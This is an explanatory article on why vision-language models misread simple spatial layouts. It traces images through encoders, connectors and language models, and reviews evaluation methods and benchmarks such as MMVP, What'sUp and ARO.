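# How vision-language models misread simple spatial layouts

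## How a vision-language model turns a layout into words

A vision-language model, which many papers call a "multimodal LLM", is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a question and a photograph, chart or screenshot, it writes an answer. Such models caption photographs, read documents, write the code for a web page from a picture of it, and operate computers by clicking on a screen. These tasks require identifying objects, and most also require working out how the objects are arranged, such as which button is above another or which column a number belongs to. Models often get the arrangement wrong even when they name every object correctly.

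"Simple layout" here means the spatial relations that can be read from a flat picture without reasoning about three-dimensional space. These are whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another, whether several shapes form a row or a column, whether two shapes touch, and which cell of a grid holds an item. Depth, changes of viewpoint and navigation require further skills and are a separate subject.

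### From pixels to an answer

A white image of 512 by 512 pixels contains three identical black squares, arranged in a row in one version and in a column in another. The question is whether the squares form a row or a column.

The image goes first to the vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into lists of numbers called features. The usual design is the Vision Transformer, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020). They took a network built for sentences and fed it pieces of an image in place of words. The encoder cuts the image into patches of P by P pixels, so an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches. With 16-pixel patches, the example yields 32 × 32 = 1,024. (*Grid2Matrix*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the same dimensions for a test in which models copy colored grids into tables of numbers.) Each patch holds 16 ×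 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned matrix converts into the patch's starting vector.

If each square is 32 pixels wide and its edges lie on patch borders, it fills exactly four patches. Both images then consist of 12 black patches and 1,012 white ones, and the row differs from the column only in where the black patches lie.

A transformer has no built-in representation of position. Its attention layers let every patch vector take in information from every other according to content, so shuffling the patches would shuffle the outputs in the same way and change nothing else. Without position information, the encoder would compute the same collection of vectors for the row and for the column. The position code prevents this by supplying numbers that indicate where in the image each patch lies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector for each place in the sequence, while many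 newer encoders rotate the patch vectors by angles that depend on row and column. The learned vectors carry no information about two dimensions when training starts, so the network must learn from data that patch 33 lies directly below patch 1.

How much the position code matters depends on the question. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left it out, turning the input into what they call a "bag of patches", accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from five examples per class fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%. A network can evidently classify many pictures with no record of where anything is. But when Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, removed the horizontal part of the encoder's code from three small models, accuracy on two-option left–right questions fell from 72–90% to 48.0–50.1%, about chance level. Accuracy on up–down questions changed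 by at most 5.6 points.

Attention can use this code to assemble a layout. The vector for a black patch can come to record that similar patches lie on either side of it at the same height. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and Messica (2026) found that the dominant spatial signal originates in the encoder and spreads across the whole image, including the background. In the example, some of the evidence for "row" is therefore probably in the vectors for the white patches.

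The connector, a small network, then converts the encoder's features into visual tokens, which are vectors of the size that the language model works with. It usually produces fewer tokens than there are features. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a two-layer network that compresses each 2 by 2 block of patch features into one token. The 1,024 patches become 256 tokens in a 16 by 16 grid, and each black square that lines up with a block becomes exactly one token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the language model gets visual information from more than the final merged tokens.

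Other models compress images more. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. Google's Gemma 3 uses 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), because it averages the features of 4 by 4 patches. Each token therefore represents an area 56 pixels wide. If two small shapes fall inside that area, the model can recover their arrangement only from that token's vector or from information that attention has spread to neighboring vectors. The connector can also lose information when it converts the encoder's features. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) tried to reconstruct those features from the connector's output and identified regions of the image where this was difficult.

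The visual tokens then enter the language model in reading order, alongside the words of the question. If the row of squares is in row 8 of the token grid, at columns 4, 8 and 12, the black tokens are numbers 116, 120 and 124 of 256. If the column of squares is in column 8, at rows 4, 8 and 12, they are numbers 56, 120 and 184. The order of the tokens therefore also carries information about the layout, but to use it the model would have to treat a gap of 64 as four rows of 16. Language models also assign their own positions to the tokens. Cui, Yang and colleagues distinguish three routes by which direction could reach an answer: the orientation of the content within patches, the encoder's position code, and the positions and order of tokens in the language model. The first route is unavailable here because the squares look the same in both images.

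Finally, the language model computes a score for every possible next piece of text and uses those scores to write its answer. In multiple-choice tests, researchers often skip the writing and take the option whose letter scores highest. Either way, whether the model answers "row" or "column" depends on the wording of the question and any tendencies it learned in training, as well as on the image.

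### Where the layout gets lost or overridden

A layout can be lost during encoding if the encoder gives two different arrangements nearly the same features. The AllSpark Team (2026), in *ResVision*, showed this for fine detail in Qwen3.8. They took pairs of striped patterns, one dark wherever the other was light, with two stripe cycles per token width, and measured the cosine distance between the resulting vectors (0 for the same direction, 2 for opposite directions). The distance fell from 1.42 right after the images were cut into patches to 0.07 in the final visual tokens, a difference so small that the language model can hardly respond to it.

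Borders between tokens also degrade the features of objects they cut through, so the example keeps its squares on the grid. When the team fitted three objects into the space of two tokens, the border cut through the middle object, whose features lost 57% of the contrast that set it apart from its neighbors.

A model can also encode a layout but fail at binding, the step that attaches a relation to the right objects. It may recognize both dogs in a photograph "yet confuse which is left of the other" (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond Correct Answers*, 2026). Its features might represent a cup, a plate, and one thing to the left of another without specifying which object is on the left. The three squares are interchangeable, so whether they form a row doesn't depend on which is which. A model that fails on the squares therefore has some problem other than confusing one object with another,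 whereas a failure on the cup and plate could have either cause.

A vision-language model can fail to put a layout into words even when its encoder has kept the arrangement. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy a 12 by 12 grid in three colors. It got 35% of the cells right, compared with 33% for random guessing. They then trained a small classifier on features from the same model's encoder, and it recovered much denser 32 by 32 grids without an error, at one cell per patch of the 512-pixel image.

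A model's prior, the answer it tends to give whatever the image shows, can also override the layout. In tests by Cui, Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of left–right questions, although "left" was correct for 47.8%. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) compared the answers that three LLaVA-family models gave from a question's text alone with those they gave when a photograph was included. Accuracy was 22–37 points lower where the photograph contradicted the text-only answer.

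A wrong answer looks the same in each of these cases, and a model that relies on a prior also gets many answers right, so telling the cases apart requires a systematic method.

### Chance levels and matched pairs

The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 1/2 with two options and 1/4 with four. *FactoryBench* (2026) points out that a score of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing in the first case but is above chance in the second. Chance also depends on whether cells or whole grids are scored. In a 3 by 3 grid with three colors, a guesser gets on average a third of the cells right but the entire grid only once in 3⁹ = 19,683 attempts.

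Chance levels assume that the correct answers are evenly spread, but often they are not. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a set of above/below questions in which "above" was correct for 31% and "below" for 69%, so a model that always answered "below" would have scored 69%. The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "above" questions and the accuracy on "below" questions, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

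Pair scoring is stricter. The tester asks the same question about two images that have opposite correct answers, such as a photograph with the cup on the left and one with the cup on the right, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always answers "left" gets 50% of the single questions right but 0% of the pairs. A model that guesses at random between the two answers gets 25% of the pairs right. Suppose a model reads the layout correctly in 20% of the pairs and repeats one answer for both images in the rest. It scores 20% on pairs but 60% on single questions, which could look like modest competence.

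*NaturalBench* (2024), a benchmark of natural photographs, scores its questions this way. It also has a stricter measure, which asks two questions about each of two images and requires all four answers to be correct. The researchers chose this scoring because a version of GPT-3.5 that they trained on questions and answers alone, without images, did far better than chance on popular benchmarks and sometimes as well as a vision-language model trained with the images.

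### Blank images

The blank-image control checks how well a model scores without seeing the image. The tester repeats each question with a plain gray picture of the same size, and any accuracy that remains did not come from the original image. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models on its 960 questions with the image and again without it, giving some models a gray image and others none. Scores fell from 57–94% to 49–60%.

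The control is most informative when researchers apply it to one relation at a time, as Liao and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On left–right questions, replacing the image with a gray rectangle lowered accuracy from 82% to 49%, so the correct answers had depended on the picture. On above–below questions, accuracy was 59% with the picture and 60% without it. Because a gray rectangle is an unusual input that might disrupt the model in some irrelevant way, they also tried black images, noise, scrambled patches and real photographs from other questions, and found the same pattern each time.

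With the gray image, balanced accuracy on above–below was still 70%. A model that always answered "above" would get 50%, so the wording of the questions must have hinted at the answers, presumably through the objects they name, since lamps tend to hang above tables. A prior can therefore be a sensible expectation about the objects rather than one fixed word, and such a prior will be right fairly often.

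### Probes, and what they leave open

The tools described so far examine a model's answers. To find out what the model's features contain before it answers, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the features as input. For the squares, researchers would run a thousand row images and a thousand column images through the encoder, store the features h, and fit a classifier ŷ = g(Wh + b), where ŷ is the predicted label. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe labels new images correctly, the features contain information that distinguishes rows from columns.

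A probe needs its own chance level, because even a simple classifier can find accidental patterns in a small sample. Liao and colleagues retrained theirs on shuffled labels and got 57% accuracy for left–right and 63% for above–below, against 85% and 94% with the true labels. What a probe tests also depends on where it reads the model. The one in *Grid2Matrix* read the encoder's output before the connector, so it tests encoding. Liao and colleagues read the language model's state at the point of answering, which the question has already influenced. When they probed the pooled image tokens instead, accuracy was only 59–67%.

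High probe accuracy shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that features can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already found that language models can encode properties incidentally, without relying on them for their task.

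For example, the probe read the above–below relation better than any other, at 94%, although the model's accuracy on it was the same with a blank image. When Liao and colleagues amplified the signal for above and below inside the language model, accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. But the same intervention raised accuracy by 19 points with a gray image, against 21 with the real one, so it had almost entirely amplified the prior rather than brought out hidden spatial knowledge.

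A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form too complicated for a small classifier to detect.

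## What "Eyes Wide Shut" found about image encoders

Developers built most open vision-language models of 2023 by connecting a language model to a ready-made CLIP encoder, which had learned to match whole images with captions. Any picture that CLIP encodes badly could therefore cause errors in every model built on it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such pictures, turned them into a benchmark, and argued from the results that the encoder might be the bottleneck.

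### The search for CLIP-blind pairs

CLIP produces one summary vector per image, the embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings u and v agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two photographs of the same scene should have similar embeddings, so a high value isn't necessarily a mistake. Tong and colleagues therefore needed a separate measure of how different two images look, and took it from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

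"Eyes Wide Shut" searched ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. In one pair, a dog rests its head on a carpet in the first image and on the floor in the second. Their similarity is 0.95 in CLIP and 0.58 in DINOv2. The researchers reasoned that when CLIP gives images that look so different almost the same embedding, it has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

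The researchers then picked out a visible difference in each pair by hand and wrote a question about it with two answer options. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Some questions are about layout, such as whether cookies are stacked on top of other cookies. Many more are about other details, such as whether a lock is locked, whether a butterfly's feet are visible, or how many of an animal's eyes can be seen.

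MMVP scores don't measure how often CLIP-based models fail on ordinary pictures, because the search kept only pairs of images that CLIP's embeddings barely separate. The benchmark also favors DINOv2, since the search kept only pairs that DINOv2 does separate. Swapping the two encoders in the search might have produced a benchmark that favored CLIP instead.

### Scores below chance

The researchers asked the models each question separately, so no model saw both images of a pair at once. They used pair scoring, under which guessing earns 25%, and tested the models between September and December 2023.

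| Tested on MMVP | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 95.7 |
| Gemini | 40.7 |
| GPT-4V | 38.7 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7 |
| Bard | 19.0 |
| Bing Chat | 17.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 16.7 |
| mini-GPT4 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA | 6.0 |

The human figure comes from four volunteers. Tong and colleagues describe it as the share of questions answered correctly, a more lenient measure than the pair scoring used for the models. Pair scoring would put the human figure between 91.4% and 95.7%, so the gap between humans and models would hardly change.

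Six of the eight models did worse than guessing because they kept giving the same answer to both images in a pair. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024), a direct reply to Tong and colleagues, reports a new run of LLaVA-1.5 in which the model answered 61.7% of single questions and 25.3% of pairs correctly. It therefore got both answers right in 38 pairs, one right in 109 and none right in 3. The two images in a pair have opposite correct answers, so the model gave the same answer twice in the 109 pairs (73%) where it got exactly one right. Larger commercial models also did this. When asked whether a dog faces left or right, GPT-4V and Gemini, like LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each gave the same answer for the dog facing left and the dog facing right.

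A model might give the same answer to both images because their features are too similar to tell apart, or because a prior in the language model outweighs a difference that the features do contain. Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by running GPT-4V twice more. It scored 38.7% originally, 40.3% when they swapped the order of the options, and 37.3% when they labeled the options with numbers instead of letters. They concluded that the fault lies in the model's vision. But these runs only rule out a preference for the first option or for a particular letter. A model that favors the word "open" wherever it appears in the question would score about the same in all three runs and still give the same answer to both images.

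### Nine patterns, ten encoders

To find out what kinds of detail CLIP misses, the researchers gave GPT-4 the MMVP questions and answer options and asked it for general patterns. It returned nine, which they illustrated with pairs of images:

- orientation and direction (a rabbit facing left or right)
- presence of specific features (tulips or no tulips)
- state and condition (a butterfly's wings open or closed)
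- quantity and count (one drink or two)
- positional and relational context (glasses to the left or right of a slipper)
- color and appearance (a light or dark blue sky)
- structural and physical characteristics (fruit cut in half or whole)
- text ("11:54" or "11:59")
- viewpoint and perspective (flowers from above or from the side)

Of the nine patterns, "positional and relational context" is the closest to simple layout. GPT-4 identified the patterns from the wording of the questions, using a prompt that already described them as things the encoder "struggles with". The patterns therefore sort the differences that the researchers chose to ask about. To show that CLIP is especially weak on these patterns, the researchers would need to compare these pairs with pairs that CLIP separates well.

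The next test left out the language model. For MMVP-VLM, Tong and colleagues turned questions into short captions and added a few, so that each pattern had 15 pairs, or 135 in total. An encoder has to match two images with two captions and gets credit only if both matches are right. They tested ten CLIP-type encoders from several developers, with 428 million to 5 billion parameters, to see whether larger networks and more training data would remove the failures.

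Average scores ranged from 19.3% for OpenAI's original CLIP to 39.3% for DFN ViT-H-14, which has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on more carefully filtered data. Tong and colleagues judged that scale had helped with only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition", where the best encoders reached 66.7% and 73.3%. On "positional and relational context", scores ranged from 6.7% to 33.3%, and size made no consistent difference. MetaCLIP ViT-L-14, one of the smallest encoders, scored highest, while a MetaCLIP model with more than twice as many parameters tied for lowest. The 5-billion-parameter EVA02 scored 26.7%.

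These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 15 pairs, so 6.7% is one pair and 33.3% is five. An encoder that guessed independently for each image would get 3.75 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so none of the ten results on this pattern is clearly different from guessing. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns against interpreting the score for any one category from a single run. For example, in the original table, OpenAI's CLIP got 53.3% on color with images 224 pixels wide and 20.0% with images 336 pixels wide, and it's hard to see why sharper images would make colors more difficult. The table does support the weaker claim that ten encoders, some of them very large, showed no sign of being able to match left and right with the correct captions.

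### From the encoder's weaknesses to the model's

Tong and colleagues then compared CLIP's scores on the nine patterns with those of complete vision-language models. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship, was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. The researchers took this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it.

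Nine data points, each based on a handful of pairs, are few for such a conclusion. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.09 to 0.93. Google's Bard and Gemini also correlated with CLIP about as strongly as InstructBLIP did, at 0.79 and 0.72, although Google had not disclosed that either used CLIP. Tong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's limitations affect some closed models too. It is equally possible that some patterns are hard for any model that learns from captioned web images, in which case the scores would correlate even if the encoder were not the cause. GPT-4V's correlation was weak, at 0.31, but with only nine patterns the true correlation could still be strong.

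### Mixing in a second encoder

A better test of cause is to change the encoder and see whether the answers change. Tong and colleagues did this with DINOv2, in two designs called Mixture-of-Features. Both start from LLaVA, which normally uses only a CLIP encoder.

The additive design blends the two encoders' features before they reach the connector:

F = α · F_CLIP + (1 − α) · F_DINOv2

"Eyes Wide Shut" trained a separate model for each of seven mixtures. It measured visual accuracy with MMVP and the ability to follow instructions with LLaVA's benchmark.

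| Share of DINOv2 (1 − α) | MMVP pairs (%) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 0.625 | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 0.75 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.875 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 13.4 | 68.5 |

As the share of DINOv2 rose to three quarters, the MMVP score more than tripled, while instruction following fell by 6 points. Beyond that share, both declined. DINOv2 was trained without captions, which may be why its features are harder for the language model to connect with words.

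The interleaved design gives each encoder its own connector instead of averaging their features. The language model receives the tokens from both, alternating between CLIP and DINOv2 in their original spatial order. This doubled the number of visual tokens from 256 to 512, raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%, and slightly improved instruction following, to 82.8. The extra tokens alone don't explain the gain, because plain LLaVA scored 6.0% when given larger images that produced 576 tokens.

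Interleaving helped the stronger LLaVA-1.5 less, and this time it lowered results on other tests. It raised the model's score from 24.7% to 31.3% at the same image size, but with twice as many tokens. The instruction-following score dropped from 84.7 to 81.8, and accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, dropped from 61.3% to 58.7%.

The encoder does make a difference, because changing the features in the original LLaVA experiments changed the answers while the language model and training recipe stayed the same. But the result for pure DINOv2 is hard to reconcile with the idea that separating the images is what matters. MMVP includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates, yet a model that used only DINOv2 features still failed on 87% of them. All of the original LLaVA variants scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

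A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared vision-language models that started from different encoders, with and without a new training method called LaVer. Under ordinary training, the CLIP model scored 26.0 on MMVP and the DINOv2 model scored 26.7, so changing the encoder made almost no difference. LaVer raised the CLIP model to 37.0 but the DINOv2 model only to 28.0. The paper probably didn't use Tong and colleagues' pair scoring, since 37.0% of 150 pairs is not a whole number, but its scores can still be compared with each other. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder that also learned from captions, scored highest both without LaVer (38.3) and with it (43.7). The quality of the encoder evidently matters, but learning without captions was no advantage in this experiment.

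### Can a model tell near-identical embeddings apart?

Li and colleagues questioned the step from "similar" to "blind". They call the high similarity of two visibly different images an "erroneous agreement", and they show with a small example why it need not mean that information is lost. Take the vectors

u = (10, 11, 12) and v = (12, 11, 10).

The cosine similarity of u and v is 361/365, or 0.989, well above the 0.95 threshold. Yet their components are in reverse order, so subtracting the third component from the first gives −2 for u and +2 for v, which distinguishes them every time. The similarity is high because the vectors have a large part in common, which doesn't affect this difference.

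Real embeddings have hundreds of components, and much of what they encode is shared between two photographs of the same objects. A photograph of a cup to the left of a plate matches one of a cup to the right of it in nearly everything but position. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes the general point that two images with opposite labels may have enough other content in common to be "justifiably similar". It also found that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign of a badly organized embedding space.

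To test whether a vision-language model can use such small differences, Li and colleagues chose What'sUp, a benchmark of staged photographs that show the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. The average CLIP similarity of the left–right pairs exceeds 0.99, so CLIP is blind to their differences by the standard of *Eyes Wide Shut?*. The researchers gave each image with two captions to CLIP and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same CLIP encoder unchanged.

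In the first part of the benchmark, CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of the left–right images, but it got both images right in only 1.9% of pairs because it nearly always picked the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5 got 99.0% of the images and 98.1% of the pairs right. In the second part, which uses other objects, LLaVA-1.5 got every left–right pair right, compared with 10.8% for CLIP. CLIP's encoder therefore passed on enough information for another network to tell left from right, even if CLIP's matching score doesn't reflect it.

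This is strong evidence against treating high similarity as proof of blindness, though it has limits. Choosing between two captions is easy. When Li and colleagues offered all four captions ("left of", "right of", "on" and "under" in the first part), LLaVA-1.5 was right for 62.1% of the images in the first part and 74.0% in the second, where chance is 25%. It got all four images right in 14.6% of the sets in the first part and 23.5% in the second. Also, CLIP's matching score uses one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 visual tokens from the encoder, one per patch. The arrangement may be much easier to read from the tokens.

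The summary vector holds some of this kind of information, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that linear classifiers could tell from CLIP's image embeddings which color belonged to which shape, a pairing that CLIP misses when matching images to captions.

Li and colleagues tested several differences between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 that might explain why CLIP fails where LLaVA-1.5 succeeds. LLaVA-1.5 had trained on better data, including about 13,000 examples that contain "left" or "right", so they trained CLIP further on the same data. Its pair score on the first left–right set went from 1.9% to 2.0%. When they added captions with the direction reversed, to make CLIP learn the difference, it scored 1.0%. They then replaced CLIP's text encoder with one made from a large language model, and the results stayed around chance. They froze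 the image encoder in most of these runs, but training it as well brought little consistent improvement.

The remaining factor, discussed in the next section, was that CLIP relates images to text through a single similarity score between two vectors. The researchers say they lacked the computing resources to train CLIP from scratch or in larger batches, so they could not determine how much each factor contributes.

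### Why LLaVA-1.5 still fails on MMVP

If LLaVA-1.5 can tell such similar images apart, its score of 25.3% on MMVP needs another explanation. Li and colleagues suspected that the language model underuses the visual information it receives and tested this in two ways.

One was to change how the model writes its answer. A method called M3ID computes the scores for the next piece of text twice, once with the image (l_c) and once without it (l_u). The second set reflects the model's prior. Whenever the model is not already confident, the method adds a multiple of the difference:

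l_c + (e^(λt) − 1) · (l_c − l_u)

Here t is the position in the answer. With the value they used, λ = 0.15, the multiplier is 0.16 for the first piece of text and 3.5 for the tenth. It increases to counteract the model's tendency to lose track of the image in longer answers. Using this multiplier raised the pair score from 25.3% to 31.3%, the same score Tong and colleagues got by adding a second encoder to the same model. The gain was only nine pairs, but it required no new visual information.

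The other test measured whether the images shift the model's preferences in the right direction, even when the shift is too small to change the answer. Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 90% for the butterfly with open wings and 70% for the one with closed wings. It answers "open" both times, so it fails the pair under normal scoring. Li and colleagues counted such a pair as correct because the probability of "open" is lower for the closed wings. A guesser would get half the pairs right this way. LLaVA-1.5 got 73.3% right, and CLIP, which had scored 14.0% under normal pair scoring, got 64.0%.

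Roughly, a model that has usable information about a fraction k of the pairs and guesses on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 73.3% corresponds to k = 47%. By this estimate, LLaVA-1.5 had usable information about nearly half of the pairs, although it answered only a quarter of all pairs correctly. In the other half, its preferences didn't reflect the difference between the images. The explanation that Tong and colleagues favored, that the encoder loses the difference, could account for many of these pairs, at least in MMVP, whose images are more varied than the staged photographs of What'sUp. The encoder may also have kept the difference in a form that the language model couldn't use at all.

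The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Tong and colleagues showed that models built on CLIP fail on images that CLIP barely separates, and that using different features can help. Li and colleagues showed that similar embeddings can still contain information about layout, and that part of the failure happens after encoding. The second result matters more for telling left from right in simple photographs, because the encoder has been shown to provide the information the model needs in those cases.

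### MMVP scores since 2024

The scores in *Eyes Wide Shut?* are now out of date. In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven later models on the same 300 questions. They did their own sorting of the questions into the nine patterns and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Their percentages for "positional and relational context" correspond to 16 pairs.

| Model | All nine patterns, pairs (%) | Positional and relational context, pairs correct |
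|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 84.2 | 13 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.4 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 9 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 9 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.3 | 10 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.5 | 8 of 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.6 | 8 of 16 |
| Pixtral Large | 57.6 | 7 of 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.8 | 7 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 8 of 16 |
| Grok 4 | 39.7 | 4 of 16 |

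The overall column averages the nine patterns with equal weight, although some contain five times as many pairs as others. If every pair counts equally, as in Tong and colleagues' scoring, GPT-4o gets 71.3%, compared with 38.7% for GPT-4V in 2023. By that measure, all eleven models beat Gemini's 40.7%, the best score of 2023, though Grok 4 only narrowly, at 44.0%. The eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the table is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

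Other publications report higher scores that are easy to misread. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) lists 77.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 80.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 84.7% for GPT-4o and 86.3% for GPT-5. These must be percentages of single questions, for which chance is 50%, because no whole number of pairs out of 150 gives 86.3%. The GPT-4o score works out at 254 correct answers out of 300, one fewer than in the single-question results of Basappa and colleagues. GPT-5's score on pairs would be between 73% and 86%, depending on how its 41 wrong answers were distributed across the pairs.

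On average, models answered 52.3% of the position pairs correctly, the lowest score among the nine patterns, compared with 80.3% for the presence of specific features. Scores for counting and orientation were about four points higher than for position, a difference of less than one pair. Llama 3.2's lead over newer and generally more capable models is surprising. Meta released it eight months after the benchmark came out, so its training data may have included the questions, though the results don't establish that.

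Grok 4's errors differ in kind from LLaVA-1.5's. On orientation, Grok 4 answered 12 of 30 individual questions correctly and got both answers right in 5 of 15 pairs, so it got both wrong in 8 pairs. A model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair always gets one right. Grok 4 may have noticed the difference between the images but reversed the directions, or it may have given answers that the grader did not accept.

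## Why caption matching teaches little about left and right

CLIP is trained to raise the similarity score for matching images and captions and lower it for all other pairs. A model can do this almost perfectly on ordinary web captions without encoding which of two objects is on the left.

### The contrastive loss

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that each produce one vector of length 1. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both on 400 million captioned images from the web. Their first model predicted the words of each caption, but it learned to recognize ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that ignored word order. Matching whole captions instead of predicting their words made learning another four times as efficient.

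Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. If u_j is the vector of image j and v_k the vector of caption k, their cosine similarity is s_jk = u_j · v_k, and the contrastive loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_j [ log( e^(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_jk/τ) ) + log( e^(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_kj/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image j, among all N captions. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption j. The loss approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100 and used batches of 32,768 pairs.

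### What a batch rewards

Suppose a batch contains four photographs with the captions "a cup to the left of a plate", "a dog under a table", "a red car" and "two boats". A model that encodes only which objects are present might give matching pairs a similarity of 0.3 and all others 0.1. If 1/τ is 100, each correct caption gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3e^(−20)), which is within a hundred-millionth of 1. The loss is already almost zero, so learning what "left" means would barely reduce it.

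If the reversed scene, "a cup to the right of a plate", replaces the boats, the model gives both cup-and-plate captions the same score for both photographs, so each correct caption gets a probability of only 1/2. That adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the loss on each of the two items, or 0.35 on average over the batch. To lower the loss, the model now has to represent "left" and "right" differently and connect them with some difference between the photographs.

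In a batch of 32,768, one reversed pair would raise the average loss by only 0.00004, and such pairs hardly ever occur. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, counted twelve spatial expressions in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. After excluding uses such as "under $25", they found these expressions in 0.22% of captions, and "to the left of" in only 0.0005%. At that rate, the phrase would appear about once in six batches, and the same batch would almost never contain a second photograph of the same objects with their positions reversed.

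Captions that mention left or right are not always reliable, because "left" may mean the viewer's left or that of a person in the picture. People also tend to leave out what seems obvious, such as that a house stands above the water. Kamath and colleagues found some evidence that frequency matters. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of captions, more than all twelve expressions combined. They tested two CLIP models trained on LAION on which of two objects was behind the other, a task where chance is 50%. The models were right 52% of the time when the captions used "behind" and 67% when they used "in the background".

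### Two benchmarks that exposed the failure

In an early test on computer-generated scenes, *ReCLIP* (2022) found that CLIP's scores "largely do not take spatial relations into account". Two larger benchmarks then showed how widespread the problem was. Most of the models they tested were caption matchers like CLIP, although the benchmark papers call them "vision-language models".

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built the ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order) benchmark from existing photographs. In its relation test, a model chooses between a caption and the same caption with the objects swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 59% on average over 48 relations, but 49% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of". None of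 the other three models tested scored above 52% on either. These two relations make up 65% of the 23,937 test cases, but the average gives every relation equal weight, which hides most of the failure.

In the order test, a model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%. CLIP chose the original for 46% of images in one photograph collection and 59% in the other. BLIP, a model that also learned to write captions, chose it for only 32% and 37%.

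Yuksekgonul and colleagues also showed that standard tests didn't require models to use word order. On the COCO photographs, BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81% of images, and for 69% when the words in every caption were shuffled. Cutting each image into four vertical strips and shuffling them, which destroys most left–right relations, reduced the figure to 71%. CLIP's accuracy fell from 50% to 34% when the words were shuffled, so comparing it to an unordered "bag of words" is somewhat too strong.

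To fix this, the researchers trained CLIP further on similar images and on captions with swapped words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from 59%, and 100% on "eating", up from 57%. But it scored only 50% on left and right, and its accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture, but it can't do this for left and right, because a cup is as likely to be on the left of a plate as on the right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing odd sentences.

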